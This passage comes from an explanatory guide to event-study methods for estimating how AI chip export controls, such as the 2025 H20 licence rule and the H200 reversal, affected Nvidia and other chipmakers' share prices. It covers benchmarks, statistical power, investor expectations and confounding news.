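Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show how much the choice of comparison shares can matter by recalculating a well-known result. In November 2008, news leaked that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary, and an earlier study had found that shares of financial firms connected to him rose. Over eleven trading days, firms connected through his schedule gained 2.6% relative to unconnected ones. But the market rose more than 6% on each of the first two days and fell 8.4% on another, and connected firms had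 an average beta of 1.43, against 0.83 for the comparison firms. Most of the gain may have come from this difference in beta. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu chose comparison shares that had moved with the connected firms before the news, the estimate shrank to 0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Synthetic control uses a weighted mix of unaffected shares to predict what the affected group would have returned without the event. The mix is selected from a large set of shares to match the group's returns before the event as closely as possible. The method works better for a group than for one company, because a single share's returns are too erratic for any mix to match closely.

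A more common remedy is a factor model, which adds other returns to the market model. The Fama–French three-factor model, for example, adds the return of small companies minus that of large ones (SMB) and the return of cheap companies minus that of expensive ones (HML):

R = a + bRₘ + sSMB + hHML + e

The additional factors help when the affected companies share a trait with many others and companies with that trait happened to do well or badly that day. For example, if small companies everywhere rose that day, a study of small Chinese chip suppliers should account for that rise. For one very large company on a quiet day, the factors barely change the estimated abnormal return.

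They also matter less in studies that average over many unrelated dates, because the errors tend to cancel. There are few AI policy announcements to average over, and governments don't choose their dates at random. For example, BIS may tighten controls when relations with China are poor and investors are nervous. In a simulation by Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, the true effect was 3%. When the events fell on days with unusually high returns for small companies, a model with only the market factor overstated the effect by 2.7 percentage points.

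### Finding a benchmark that the policy doesn't move

The market model assumes that the news doesn't affect the benchmark. Nvidia makes up so much of the main US indices that this can't be quite true. When a control pushes Nvidia down, Nvidia pulls the index down, and the model then treats part of the company's own loss as a general market fall. If Nvidia has a weight w in the index and the control affects no other company in it, then:

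measured effect = true effect × (1 − b × w)

In April 2025 Nvidia made up roughly 6% of the S&P 500, so its own move was part of the market return it was measured against. With a beta of 1.8, the model captures about 89% of the true effect, so the measured −2.9% corresponds to about −3.3%, a difference of nearly $10 billion in market value. The error is larger for TSMC, which accounts for more than a third of Taiwan's main index. At a weight of 35% and a beta of 1.2, the model would miss 42% of the effect. Recalculating the index without the company and estimating beta again corrects the error.

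An export control changes the value of Nvidia's rivals too, so adjusting Nvidia's return with a chip index can remove part of the control's effect along with other news about the chip industry. The H20 requirement, for example, covered any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth, including AMD's MI308. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick describe an industry index as one of the usual choices in fraud cases. It suits those cases because a false statement by one company seldom changes the value of its rivals.

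Suppose a control takes 5% off Nvidia's value and 3% off the other chipmakers in an index that excludes Nvidia. If Nvidia's beta to that index is 1.2, the model subtracts 3.6 percentage points, leaving an abnormal loss of only 1.4%. This figure measures how much worse Nvidia did than its peers, and it greatly understates the full cost of the control. It is safer to use a broad index without the affected chipmakers for the main result, and to report the result from the chip index beside it as a conservative estimate.

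Some analysts may also want an AI factor, so that a general change of mood about AI doesn't count as the policy's effect. The return on a fund of AI shares is easy to obtain, but such funds tend to hold the companies that the controls hit. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) instead builds a factor from AI use. It combines weekly growth in tokens processed (the units of text that models handle), spending and active users on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A chip control can hardly change how much people use existing models that same week, so this factor should absorb little of the policy's effect.

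The factor is still a poor control for chipmakers. It is only available weekly, so it can't be used for a one-day window. High-technology companies had an average exposure close to zero, and AMD had one of the most negative exposures in the S&P 500, so the factor would not remove much of the effect of ordinary AI news from a chipmaker's return. It could be more useful in a weekly study of many industries. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% in the days after leading AI developers released new models.

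US power companies, whose shares fell sharply along with Nvidia's on 27 January 2025, may be a better control variable for AI demand because chip controls barely affect them. An analyst could add their average return to the market model and check whether it improves the fit in the estimation period.

### Markets in different time zones

A control announced in Washington can affect the shares of TSMC in Taipei, ASML in Amsterdam and Nvidia in New York, which trade at different hours. The day each stock first reacts therefore depends on when the news breaks. The table assumes summer time in Europe and the United States.

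| News breaks | First reaction in Taipei or Hong Kong | First reaction in Amsterdam | First reaction in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 11:00 in New York | Wednesday | Tuesday, in the last half hour | Tuesday |
| Tuesday, 16:30 in New York | Wednesday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday, 16:30 in Beijing | Thursday | Wednesday | Wednesday |

Nvidia's filing came out after the New York close, so the first reaction everywhere came on Wednesday 16 April. Edwards reported before US trading opened that shares had already fallen across Asia and Europe. Trading in Taipei ended that day before the S&P 500 began its 2.2% fall, so an analyst who used that day's S&P 500 as the benchmark for TSMC would subtract a fall that Taiwanese investors hadn't yet seen.

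For an Asian share she should use the local index for the same day and add the US index for the day before:

R = a + b₁R(local, today) + b₂R(US, yesterday) + e

This worked well enough on 16 April because the S&P 500 had lost only 0.17% the day before. It works badly when the news breaks during US trading hours, because the previous day's US return then includes the reaction to the policy, and the model subtracts it. In that case she can predict the Asian return from a US index that excludes the affected companies. Or she can use a two-day window in every market, which covers the first reaction in each but adds noise.

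### How small an effect can one share show?

Share prices move every day for reasons nobody can identify, so an abnormal return is never exactly zero. To judge whether one is unusual, the analyst measures the typical size of the errors over the T days of the estimation period:

s = √(Σe² ÷ (T − 2))

The standard error of a one-day abnormal return is approximately s. If the errors on different days are independent, the standard error of a CAR over L days is s√L. Uncertainty about a and b adds to the error, but for one share on one day the addition is small compared with s.

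A result is conventionally called statistically significant if noise alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. With normally distributed errors, that means an abnormal return of at least 1.96 standard errors in either direction. A true effect of exactly that size would go undetected half the time, because noise is as likely to reduce the measured return as to increase it. The true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected.

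| Event window | Daily noise 2%: smallest significant CAR | Daily noise 2%: effect detected 80% of the time | Daily noise 3%: smallest significant CAR | Daily noise 3%: effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.9% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| 3 days | 6.8% | 9.7% | 10.2% | 14.6% |
| 5 days | 8.8% | 12.5% | 13.1% | 18.8% |
| 31 days | 21.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% | 46.8% |

These are large effects. Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion before the H20 news, so a control that cost it $50 billion would have lowered its share price by 1.8%. Even with daily noise of 2%, a one-day test would detect that loss about one time in seven. If the analyst predicts a fall beforehand and tests only for that, her chances improve a little, because the threshold drops from 3.9% to 3.3%.

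A result below the threshold is therefore weak evidence that a policy had no effect. Courts haven't always been careful about this. Fisch, Gelbach and Klick describe how a Texas court accepted that five of six disclosures had not moved the share price of Halliburton, an oil services company. For several of the dates, the court's reason was that the price change was not significant at the 5% level.

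Share prices make very large moves more often than the normal distribution predicts, and one such move in the estimation period can distort the test. Suppose Nvidia's daily noise is 2% and the 100-day estimation period includes 27 January 2025, when its abnormal return was about −15%. That day alone raises s to 2.5% and the threshold from 3.9% to 4.9%, so an abnormal return of −4.7% is no longer significant.

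Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single Firm, Single Event Studies*, tested the standard method on US share prices from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performed poorly, both in raising false alarms and in missing real effects. Their alternative, the SQ test, ranks the abnormal returns from each day of the estimation period instead of assuming that they follow a bell curve. With 200 days and a predicted fall, the event day's abnormal return is significant at the 5% level if it is lower than the tenth-lowest of those returns. A single crash in the estimation period takes up only one place in the ranking, regardless of its size.

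The SQ test still assumes that the event day would have been about as noisy as the days before it. That is doubtful for 16 April 2025, when the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.3% during the day amid news about the trade war, according to the Associated Press. Ranking that day against a calmer year would make ordinary trade-war volatility look exceptional. Noise of 3% is a safer assumption for that day than 2%.

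### Many firms, one date

Averaging over many companies should reduce noise. If twenty chip firms each have daily noise of 3% and their errors are independent, the standard error of their average abnormal return is 3% ÷ √20, or 0.7%. But firms in the same industry respond to the same news, so their errors move together even after the model has removed the market. With an average correlation ρ between the errors of N firms, the standard error of the average is:

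s × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N)

For twenty firms and a correlation of 0.3, this gives a standard error of 1.7%, so the smallest significant effect is 3.4% rather than 1.3%. The twenty firms provide about as much information as three independent ones. Adding more chip firms hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below s√ρ, which is 1.6% here.

The same problem affects studies that compare more and less exposed firms. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with three events from 2019: a tentative US–China trade deal, a British parliamentary vote against leaving the European Union without a deal, and a lunar eclipse. How much firms invested was a statistically significant predictor of their returns on each of those days, but also on 49% of all trading days that year. Other news often affected high-investment and low-investment firms differently, and the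 standard test treated that difference as an effect of the event.

They then ran such tests on ordinary days from 1991 to 2021. A test at the 1% level should raise a false alarm on one day in a hundred, but for some company characteristics it did so on nearly half of the days. Researchers often try to fix this by clustering, a correction that allows for related errors among firms in the same industry. Clustering helped, but false alarm rates still reached 34%.

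Cohn and colleagues recommend comparing the event day with earlier days. To test whether the H20 rule hurt firms with more sales in China, an analyst would regress chip firms' abnormal returns for 16 April on their share of sales to China, then run the same regression for each of the previous 199 trading days. If the slope for 16 April is among the ten most extreme of the 200, it is significant at the 5% level. Only 13% of the comparable papers that Cohn and colleagues found in leading finance journals used this kind of test, so a reader should be suspicious of small standard errors in single-date studies.

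### What the H20 rule cost Nvidia

We convert Nvidia's abnormal return into dollars by multiplying it by the company's market value before the news, which was $2.74 trillion (about 24.4 billion shares at $112.20 each). The table uses the S&P 500 as the benchmark, without correcting for Nvidia's own weight in the index. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a negative figure means a gain.

| | Beta of 1.0 | Beta of 1.8 |
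|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return | −4.7% | −2.9% |
| Estimated loss | $128 billion | $80 billion |
| Range if daily noise is 2% | $21 billion to $235 billion | −$28 billion to $187 billion |
| Range if daily noise is 3% | −$33 billion to $289 billion | −$81 billion to $241 billion |

The estimated loss is between 14 and 23 times the $5.5 billion charge. The two figures measure different things, so investors did not necessarily overreact. The charge covered chips and components that Nvidia had already bought or promised to buy. It left out the profit Nvidia would have made on H20 sales in later years, which a share price should include.

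On 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported that H20 chips had accounted for $4.6 billion of its $44.1 billion revenue in the quarter that ended on 27 April. The charge came to $4.5 billion, less than the company had warned. Investors didn't have these figures on 16 April, but they knew the business was growing. Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to Nellis.

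If H20 sales had been as profitable as the rest of Nvidia's business and had grown as fast, permanently losing about 10% of revenue would have reduced the company's value by about 10%, or $285 billion. The estimated loss is 28% to 45% of that. Investors may have thought that the government would grant some licences or drop the rule within a few years. They may also have thought that Nvidia earned less on an H20 than on its other chips, or could use the same manufacturing capacity for customers elsewhere. The share price may already have reflected some of the loss before the announcement, although Data Center Dynamics' *US govt imposes restrictions on Nvidia H20s* mentions reports from earlier that week that the chip would escape new restrictions.

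The loss could also reflect more than the H20. After earlier controls, Nvidia had replaced restricted chips with slightly different models, but it could not easily do so again because this rule also covered other chips with similar bandwidth. Investors may also have taken the rule as a sign that Washington would restrict other products or other countries next. One price change can't show how much each of these expectations contributed.

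Only one of the four ranges in the table excludes zero, so the full-day return is weak evidence that the filing lowered Nvidia's value at all. The 5.7% fall in after-hours trading on Tuesday is much better evidence because it came within hours of the filing, and a few hours usually bring far less noise than a full day, although evening prices are less reliable because trading is thin. Together, the two returns make it very likely that the licence requirement cost Nvidia's shareholders something, probably much more than the charge, but the amount is uncertain by more than $100 billion in either direction.

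## Adjusting for what investors already expected

An abnormal return captures only the part of a policy's effect that investors hadn't already expected. To estimate the whole effect, an analyst also needs to know how likely investors thought the policy was before the announcement. That probability is usually harder to find than the return.

### The correction

Suppose a chipmaker's shares would be worth C with an export control and N without it. If investors give the control a probability p, the price before the announcement is a weighted average:

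P = pC + (1 − p)N

When the government announces the control, the price moves from P to C. Subtracting P from C gives:

C − P = (1 − p)(C − N)

The full effect of the control is C − N, so the shares move by only (1 − p) times the full effect. Dividing the observed move by (1 − p) gives the full effect. If the shares fall 3% and investors had given the control a 70% chance, the full effect is 3% ÷ 0.3, or 10%. If they had given it a 50% chance, the full effect is 6%.

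These are percentages of the share price just before the announcement. At p = 0.7 and a price of $100, the chipmaker would be worth $97 a share with the control and $107 without it. If the government had dropped the plan instead, the shares would have risen $7. So when investors strongly expect a control, cancelling it moves the price more than adopting it.

Many announcements change the odds without settling the matter. If the probability moves from p₀ to p₁, the calculation becomes:

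full effect = observed return ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

For example, if an official's remark raises the chance of a control from 40% to 60% and the shares fall 1%, the full effect of the control is a 5% fall.

Dividing by a small number magnifies noise as well as the effect. The table uses the one-day test from the previous section, with daily noise of 2%.

| Probability before the announcement | Full effect implied by a 3% fall | Smallest full effect that would be significant |
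|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 3.9% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 7.8% |
| 70% | 10% | 13.1% |
| 90% | 30% | 39.2% |

If p is uncertain, the analyst can report the full effect for several values of it. She can also estimate p from a separate forecast of the full effect. If a forecast of lost sales suggests that a control should lower a chipmaker's value by 10%, and its shares fell 3%, investors must already have given the control a 70% chance. She can then look for evidence that they did.

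### Why laws and rules are hard cases

Laws tend to become certain in stages. Consider an invented AI law that would reduce a developer's value by 4%.

| Step | Probability of the law after the step | Return that day |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction of the bill | 10% | −0.4% |
| Committee approval | 30% | −0.8% |
| Vote in the first chamber | 60% | −1.2% |
| Vote in the second chamber | 90% | −1.2% |
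| Signature | 100% | −0.4% |

None of these returns comes close to the 3.9% needed for significance. Adding the five days' returns together recovers the full 4%, but it also adds up the noise, which raises the threshold to 8.8%. An analyst who studied only the signature would see a tenth of the effect. Real laws are even harder to study, because drafts, consultations and private vote counts change the odds between the official steps.

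Economists have tried for decades to measure the effects of regulation through share prices. William Schwert's 1981 article *Using Financial Data to Measure Effects of Regulation* described how to do this, and many researchers followed his suggestions, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*. Binder (1985), in *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, tested the approach on twenty major regulatory changes since 1887, using announcement dates from standard sources such as the Wall Street Journal. He found surprisingly little evidence of effects in either daily or monthly returns, and concluded that investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements.

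Some final rules do give investors new information. Ryu's *Do the SEC's Disclosure Rules Affect Shareholder Value?* examined 141 disclosure rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The average effect on firm value was neither positive nor negative, but about 61% of the final rules produced significant reactions.

Export controls suit event studies better than most regulations do. American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments, but the law exempts export controls, so investors learn about a coming control mainly from leaks and officials' remarks. The Bureau of Industry and Security used this exemption for its January 2026 rule on the H200.

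Leaks can still tell investors a good deal before an announcement. *What Were the Odds?* (Langer and Lemoine, 2020) cites a study which found that even top-secret authorisations of coups leaked to the markets. Some researchers respond by starting the event window weeks or months earlier, which adds noise.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 40 cents means traders put the chance at roughly 40%.

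*How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2011) uses prediction market prices to estimate what George W. Bush's re-election in 2004 was worth to the US stock market. On the afternoon of election day, leaked exit polls favoured John Kerry. Bush's chance of winning fell by about 30 percentage points and S&P 500 futures fell about 0.7%, which implies that a Bush victory was worth 2.3% more to the market than a Kerry victory. That night Bush's chance rose 65 points and the futures rose 1.3%, which implies a difference of 2.0%. Half-hourly data for the whole period give an estimate of 2.1%, with a standard error of 0.5%.

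They then tried the calculation without a prediction market, using nine plausible event windows and three guesses at Bush's earlier chance of winning (30%, 50% and 90%). The 27 estimates ranged from −7.5% to 12.8%, and only one was 2.1%.

Giving every event the same probability doesn't correct for what investors expected. An earlier study of presidential elections from 1928 to 1996 assumed each party had an even chance of winning and found no difference between the market's reactions to Republican and Democratic victories. When Snowberg and colleagues used historical betting odds instead, the estimated gain from a Republican victory rose from 1.3% to 3.0% and became statistically significant. A study that averages market reactions to many chip controls and treats each control as a complete surprise will also understate their effect.

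Comparing share prices with prediction-market prices over several months can be badly misleading. For 2004, the comparison suggests that re-electing Bush would raise the stock market by as much as 24%, but a stronger economy helped both share prices and his chances. A tariff dispute could also make a chip control more likely while lowering chip shares for other reasons. It is safer to compare prices over the few hours when most of the news is about the control itself.

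### What people have bet on chip exports

Prediction markets offer contracts on chip exports to China, but little money trades in them. On the exchange Kalshi, traders can bet on whether Nvidia's H200 will reach mainland China before 2027. Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), a machine-written tracker, shows the price jumping from 7% to 79% on 19 May 2026. It found no news that day to explain the jump. Reports that the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip were five days old, and Beijing was reportedly blocking the purchases.

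Trading in the contract totaled about $7,000 by late May, so a single trader could have caused the jump. Such a small market is also cheap to manipulate. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) cites researchers who warn that governments, advocacy groups and large traders may buy contracts to influence what the public expects.

The contract also covers the wrong event for a study of US policy. ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?*, which recorded a price of 65% on 3 June, requires confirmation that a chip physically arrived. Export licences and purchase orders don't count. The price therefore depends on both the chance that Washington allows sales and the chance that Beijing does.

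Contracts on legislation measure policy more directly. In May 2026 the odds on Kalshi and Polymarket that an AI chip licensing bill would become law that year fell 13 points to 29%, according to Prediction Hunt's *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%*. If the law would cost Nvidia 5% of its value, the change should have raised its shares by 0.65%, too little to distinguish from ordinary noise. The Commerce Department also withdrew a proposed global licensing framework that week, so even a larger rise would have been hard to attribute to the bill's lower odds.

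Forecasting platforms also provide probabilities, though their participants don't always have money at stake. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights in 2025. The consensus was 55% in early May and 10% with three weeks of the year left. Part of that fall reflects the approaching deadline, so an analyst shouldn't treat all of it as news about policy.

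### Option prices

Investors trade options on Nvidia's shares far more heavily than contracts on chip policy. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a later date. Suppose the shares could reach the strike only if the government adopts a certain policy. The option is then worth almost nothing without the policy, so its price beforehand is about p times its price once the policy is certain, where p is the probability investors gave the policy. If the option costs 30 cents the day before the announcement and $1 the day after, p is about 30%. Before making this calculation, Langer and Lemoine use an event study to remove the effect of other news on the option's price.

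The estimate is too high if the option would have kept some value without the policy. If it would still have been worth 10 cents, and the true probability is 30%, the price beforehand is:

0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $0.10 = $0.37

The analyst would then estimate 37%.

For a policy that lowers the share price, an analyst needs put options, which give the right to sell at a fixed price. Investors also buy puts as insurance against crashes unrelated to the policy, so puts keep more of their value whatever the government does. The method should therefore work better when a government lifts a chip control than when it imposes one. Even then, it works best for shares that move a lot on the news.

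Langer and Lemoine also estimate p from expected volatility. When investors know the date of a decision, option prices include the large move they expect that day. Once they know the outcome, that extra variance disappears. If V is the variance that disappears and J is the return caused by the announcement:

p = V ÷ (V + J²)

In the earlier example, the shares had a 70% chance of falling 3% and a 30% chance of rising 7%. With returns in percentage points, V is 0.7 × 3² + 0.3 × 7² = 21. For the 3% fall, the formula gives 21 ÷ (21 + 9) = 0.7, which matches the 70% chance.

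This calculation assumes that the outcome doesn't affect how volatile the shares will be afterwards. It also requires investors to know the date in advance, so it works better for a scheduled vote on an AI bill than for a president's social media post.

The two methods gave nearly identical results for the 2016 US election, putting the chance of the Republican sweep at 12%. Polls, bookmakers and prediction markets had implied between 7% and 26%. Langer and Lemoine then studied thirteen meetings of the oil cartel OPEC. Standard event studies suggested that its meetings had hardly moved oil prices between 2012 and 2016, but investors had anticipated most of the outcomes. After correcting for those expectations, Langer and Lemoine found that two meetings that had seemed minor were among the more important.

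### The H20 and H200 reversals

For most chip controls, the analyst has to rely on dated press reports. These show when the odds changed and in which direction, but she has to judge the size of the change herself.

In July 2025 Nvidia and AMD said they would resume selling the H20 and MI308 chips in China. The Trump administration had assured them that it would allow the sales, according to *U.S. Lifts Ban on AI Chips for China*. Some forecasters still doubted that it would. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question *NVIDIA blocked from selling H20 chips to China at August end?* stood at 20% after the news and later at 10%.

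The news therefore left the probability of lasting sales below 100%. Suppose it rose from 40% to 80%, and that those sales were worth 5% of Nvidia's value, slightly more than the larger estimate for the April restriction. The shares should then have risen by 0.4 × 5%, or 2%, which a one-day test would probably miss.

Investors had clearer warning of the decision on the H200. On 7 November 2025, *Trump Trade* (de Sa-Mota, 2025) relayed a report that the White House would not let Nvidia sell its latest scaled-down chip to China. On 24 November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Trump was considering H200 sales, according to S&P Global (2025). By then analysts had raised their average forecast of Nvidia's China revenue for the quarter by 14.4% in a month, to $12.93 billion, though few H200 sales could have come in time to count toward that quarter.

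On 8 December, Trump announced that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China in return for 25% of the proceeds. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that the decision followed weeks of talks with advisers. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported that Nvidia's shares gained 3% in regular trading on reports of a possible approval, then another 2% in the evening after the announcement. Fortune (2025) called the evening rise slight. The headline of Axios' *Trump opens door for Nvidia in China* (2025) described the market's response as a shrug.

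If the H200 news caused the whole 5% move, three-fifths of that move came before Trump's announcement. The full effect of approval still depends on how likely investors thought approval was that morning. If they gave it a 30% chance, the full effect is 5% ÷ 0.7, or about 7%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the full effect is 10%, or $450 billion at the $4.5 trillion market value that Fortune reported.

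The $450 billion equals nine years of revenue, before production costs and the government's share, from a market that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued at $50 billion for 2025. Huang expected the market to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars, so $450 billion isn't impossible, but investors would have to believe that Nvidia could keep selling there for many years. They may instead have given approval a lower chance that morning, or other news may have contributed to the 5% move.

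The formula also assumes investors saw only two possible outcomes. Trump's officials had considered everything from allowing no AI chip exports to allowing all of them, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Suppose Nvidia would be worth $100 a share with no exports, $105 with H200 exports and $110 if Trump also allowed exports of its best chips. If investors gave these outcomes chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, the price before the announcement would have been $104.50, and approval of the H200 alone would have raised it by only 50 cents.

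Dividing by 0.5 gives a full effect of about $1, which is the value of the H200 decision compared with the average of the alternatives, including the better one that investors had just lost. Compared with no exports, the decision was worth $5. To estimate that figure, an analyst needs a probability for each outcome.

By the time the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January 2026, investors had known about the policy for five weeks. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the rule as following from Trump's announcement. If investors had been 95% sure the rule was coming, and its full effect on Nvidia's share price was 7%, its publication should have moved the shares by only 0.35%.

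However, the rule's terms were new, and they affected how much the policy was worth. Only chips already on sale in the United States qualified, so Nvidia could not use the policy to sell a new chip designed for China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that applications to send the chips to China through third countries still faced a presumption of denial, as did sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only about 100 additional licence applications a year. Investors' relief that the policy had survived and their disappointment with its terms could have cancelled each other out in Nvidia's share price.

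Forecasters could also read the January news either way. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Washington would let Nvidia sell China anything more powerful than the H200 by mid-March 2026. The question, which resolved to no, lists the H200 approval as raising the odds and the formal rule's limited scope as lowering them. On 14 January the White House also announced a 25% tariff on chips in the same performance range, so price moves over a window that includes that day would reflect both policies.

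### Does lifting a control move prices as much as imposing one?

In after-hours trading, Nvidia's shares fell 5.7% after the H20 filing in April 2025 and rose 2% after the H200 announcement in December. These moves suggest that lifting a control matters less than imposing one. Yet the H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to an estimate that MEXC cites.

The difference is smaller in dollars, because Nvidia's market value had grown so much by December. The 5.7% fall in April was worth about $156 billion, and the 2% evening rise in December about $90 billion. Adding the 3% gain from regular trading on 8 December brings the rise to about $225 billion, more than the April fall. These are raw returns, and Nvidia's prospects had changed between April and December, so the figures can't establish whether lifting a control matters less than imposing one. But they make it hard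 to argue that it does from the evening reaction alone.

The reaction may still be smaller on the day a government lifts a control. Suppose a permanent ban would lower Nvidia's shares by 10%, and investors initially see a 40% chance that the government will soon reverse it at no lasting cost. A surprise ban then lowers the shares by 6%. If leaks and trade talks raise the chance of reversal to 70%, the shares recover half of that loss before any announcement, and the official reversal recovers only the other half.

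Washington can also stop sales on its own, but allowing them has little effect unless China buys. The Edge Singapore reported that Chinese authorities had told customers to avoid the H20, and Huang said before the H200's approval that he had "no clue" whether China would accept that chip. If investors saw a 40% chance that it would, they would have valued US approval at only 40% of the value of guaranteed access. Octagon AI reports that no H200s had reached China by mid-May 2026, although Nvidia later sold licensed chips from the same family there.

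US government charges reduce the gain further: 15% of the proceeds from the H20, and a requested 25% from the H200. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) suggested that Nvidia might recover the 25% by raising prices, because chips were in short supply. But in a shortage, Chinese orders compete with existing customers' orders, so access to China adds fewer sales. A shortage would also reduce Nvidia's losses from a new ban, except on chips already built for China.

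Lifting a control also won't bring back every customer who switched to Chinese chips while it was in force. Huang has long complained that controls encourage such alternatives, as Fortune reported in August 2025.

### What was new in the May 2026 guidance?

On Sunday 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a BIS spokesperson said the guidance clarified requirements in place since 2023. If investors already shared that view and expected BIS to enforce the requirement, p was close to 1 before the announcement and they had no reason to reprice chip shares.

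Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* called the guidance unexpected. It traced the possible loophole to May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. One source in the chip industry estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips through the loophole.

Suppose sales to these subsidiaries made up 4% of a chipmaker's value, and the guidance raised the chance of enforcement from 20% to 80%. The chipmaker's shares should fall by 0.6 × 4%, or 2.4%. If investors had already put the chance at 80%, the shares shouldn't move, even though enforcement would cost the company just as much.

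Nvidia said the guidance didn't affect it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. Investors may not have known about the letter, but they could see Nvidia's results and forecasts. If Nvidia had stopped selling to these subsidiaries, its forecasts would already have left out that revenue. AMD did not answer Reuters' questions. If it hadn't received a similar letter, its shares would be a better test of the guidance than Nvidia's.

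Some people in Washington may have seen the guidance coming, because an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had circulated there beforehand. An analyst should therefore check for abnormal returns in the preceding weeks as well as on Monday 1 June, and should expect the effects to differ between companies. Data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they already had, so the guidance mainly threatened their owners' future purchases. TSMC's shareholders had less to worry about because, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, the guidance did not restore the extra checks for Chinese shell companies that TSMC and other foundries had once made.

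Share price reactions from May 2025 could help show whether investors ever counted on sales through the loophole. If investors noticed the loophole at the time, chipmakers that sold to Chinese subsidiaries should have gained relative to other chipmakers when the Commerce Department said it would stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. If those chipmakers gained nothing then and lost nothing in May 2026, investors may never have priced in sales through the loophole, however many chips were sold through it.

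## Separating the policy from other news

An abnormal return measures the effect of everything investors learned about a company in the event window, apart from news that moved the whole market. If an export control and a profit warning fall in the same window, the market model cannot separate their effects. Economists call news other than the policy confounding news. It is common around AI policy announcements because news about chips, models, earnings and trade all moves the shares of the same few companies.

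### Results, market shocks and new models

Company results are the easiest news to check for, because companies publish the dates weeks ahead. An analyst can leave out any company that reports within a few days of the policy announcement. Profit warnings are harder to plan around because they have no schedule.

The market model removes the effect of a market-wide shock if its beta is right, but it works poorly for a shock to AI shares alone. Suppose investors begin to doubt that spending on AI will pay off, and the S&P 500 falls 1% while chipmakers fall 5%. With a beta of 1.8, the model explains 1.8 points of the chipmakers' fall, and the analyst may wrongly attribute the remaining 3.2 points to a policy announced that day.

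News about what AI can do moves many of the same share prices as AI policy news, in directions that are hard to predict. Early in 2026, news about AI agents lowered the share prices of software companies whose products the agents might replace. Agents also use a lot of computing power, so the same news could raise a chipmaker's share price.

Capability news can also cause the policy. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, describes how the release of Kimi K3 in July led a White House official to accuse its developer, Moonshot AI, of using restricted Nvidia chips. A few days later, the enforcement arm of BIS began reviewing how Chinese companies rent such chips abroad. An analyst who starts her event window in July to catch early leaks about the resulting rule will also capture the reaction to Kimi K3 itself, including a sharp fall in the shares of its Chinese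 rivals.

### When retaliation and signals belong in the estimate

Retaliation by another government is partly an effect of the policy, so it isn't always right to exclude it when estimating that effect. Suppose a US export control would cost a chipmaker 2% of its value, and investors see a 30% chance that China will retaliate in a way that costs it another 5%. The shares fall 3.5% on the announcement, of which 1.5 points are the expected cost of retaliation. If China does retaliate, the shares fall another 3.5 points. If China clearly decides not to, they recover 1.5 points.

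The 1.5 points belong in an estimate of what the control cost shareholders, because the control created the risk of retaliation, but not in an estimate of how many sales the control will stop. Shares of American companies that sell a lot in China but make no controlled goods can help isolate the effect of that risk, since retaliation threatens those companies and the control doesn't.

Retaliation that would have happened without the policy should not be counted in either estimate. After BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. But Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that the two countries' trade truce was already due to end in January. If it lapses, part of any new Chinese restriction may be unrelated to the rule.

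Investors also use an announcement to predict later policy. They may take a new control as a sign that Washington has become stricter in general, which would make the shares fall by more than the control's own terms justify. But The Straits Times observed that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, and he was due to meet Xi three days after the rule came out. Investors who expected him to trade the rule away would have sold less.

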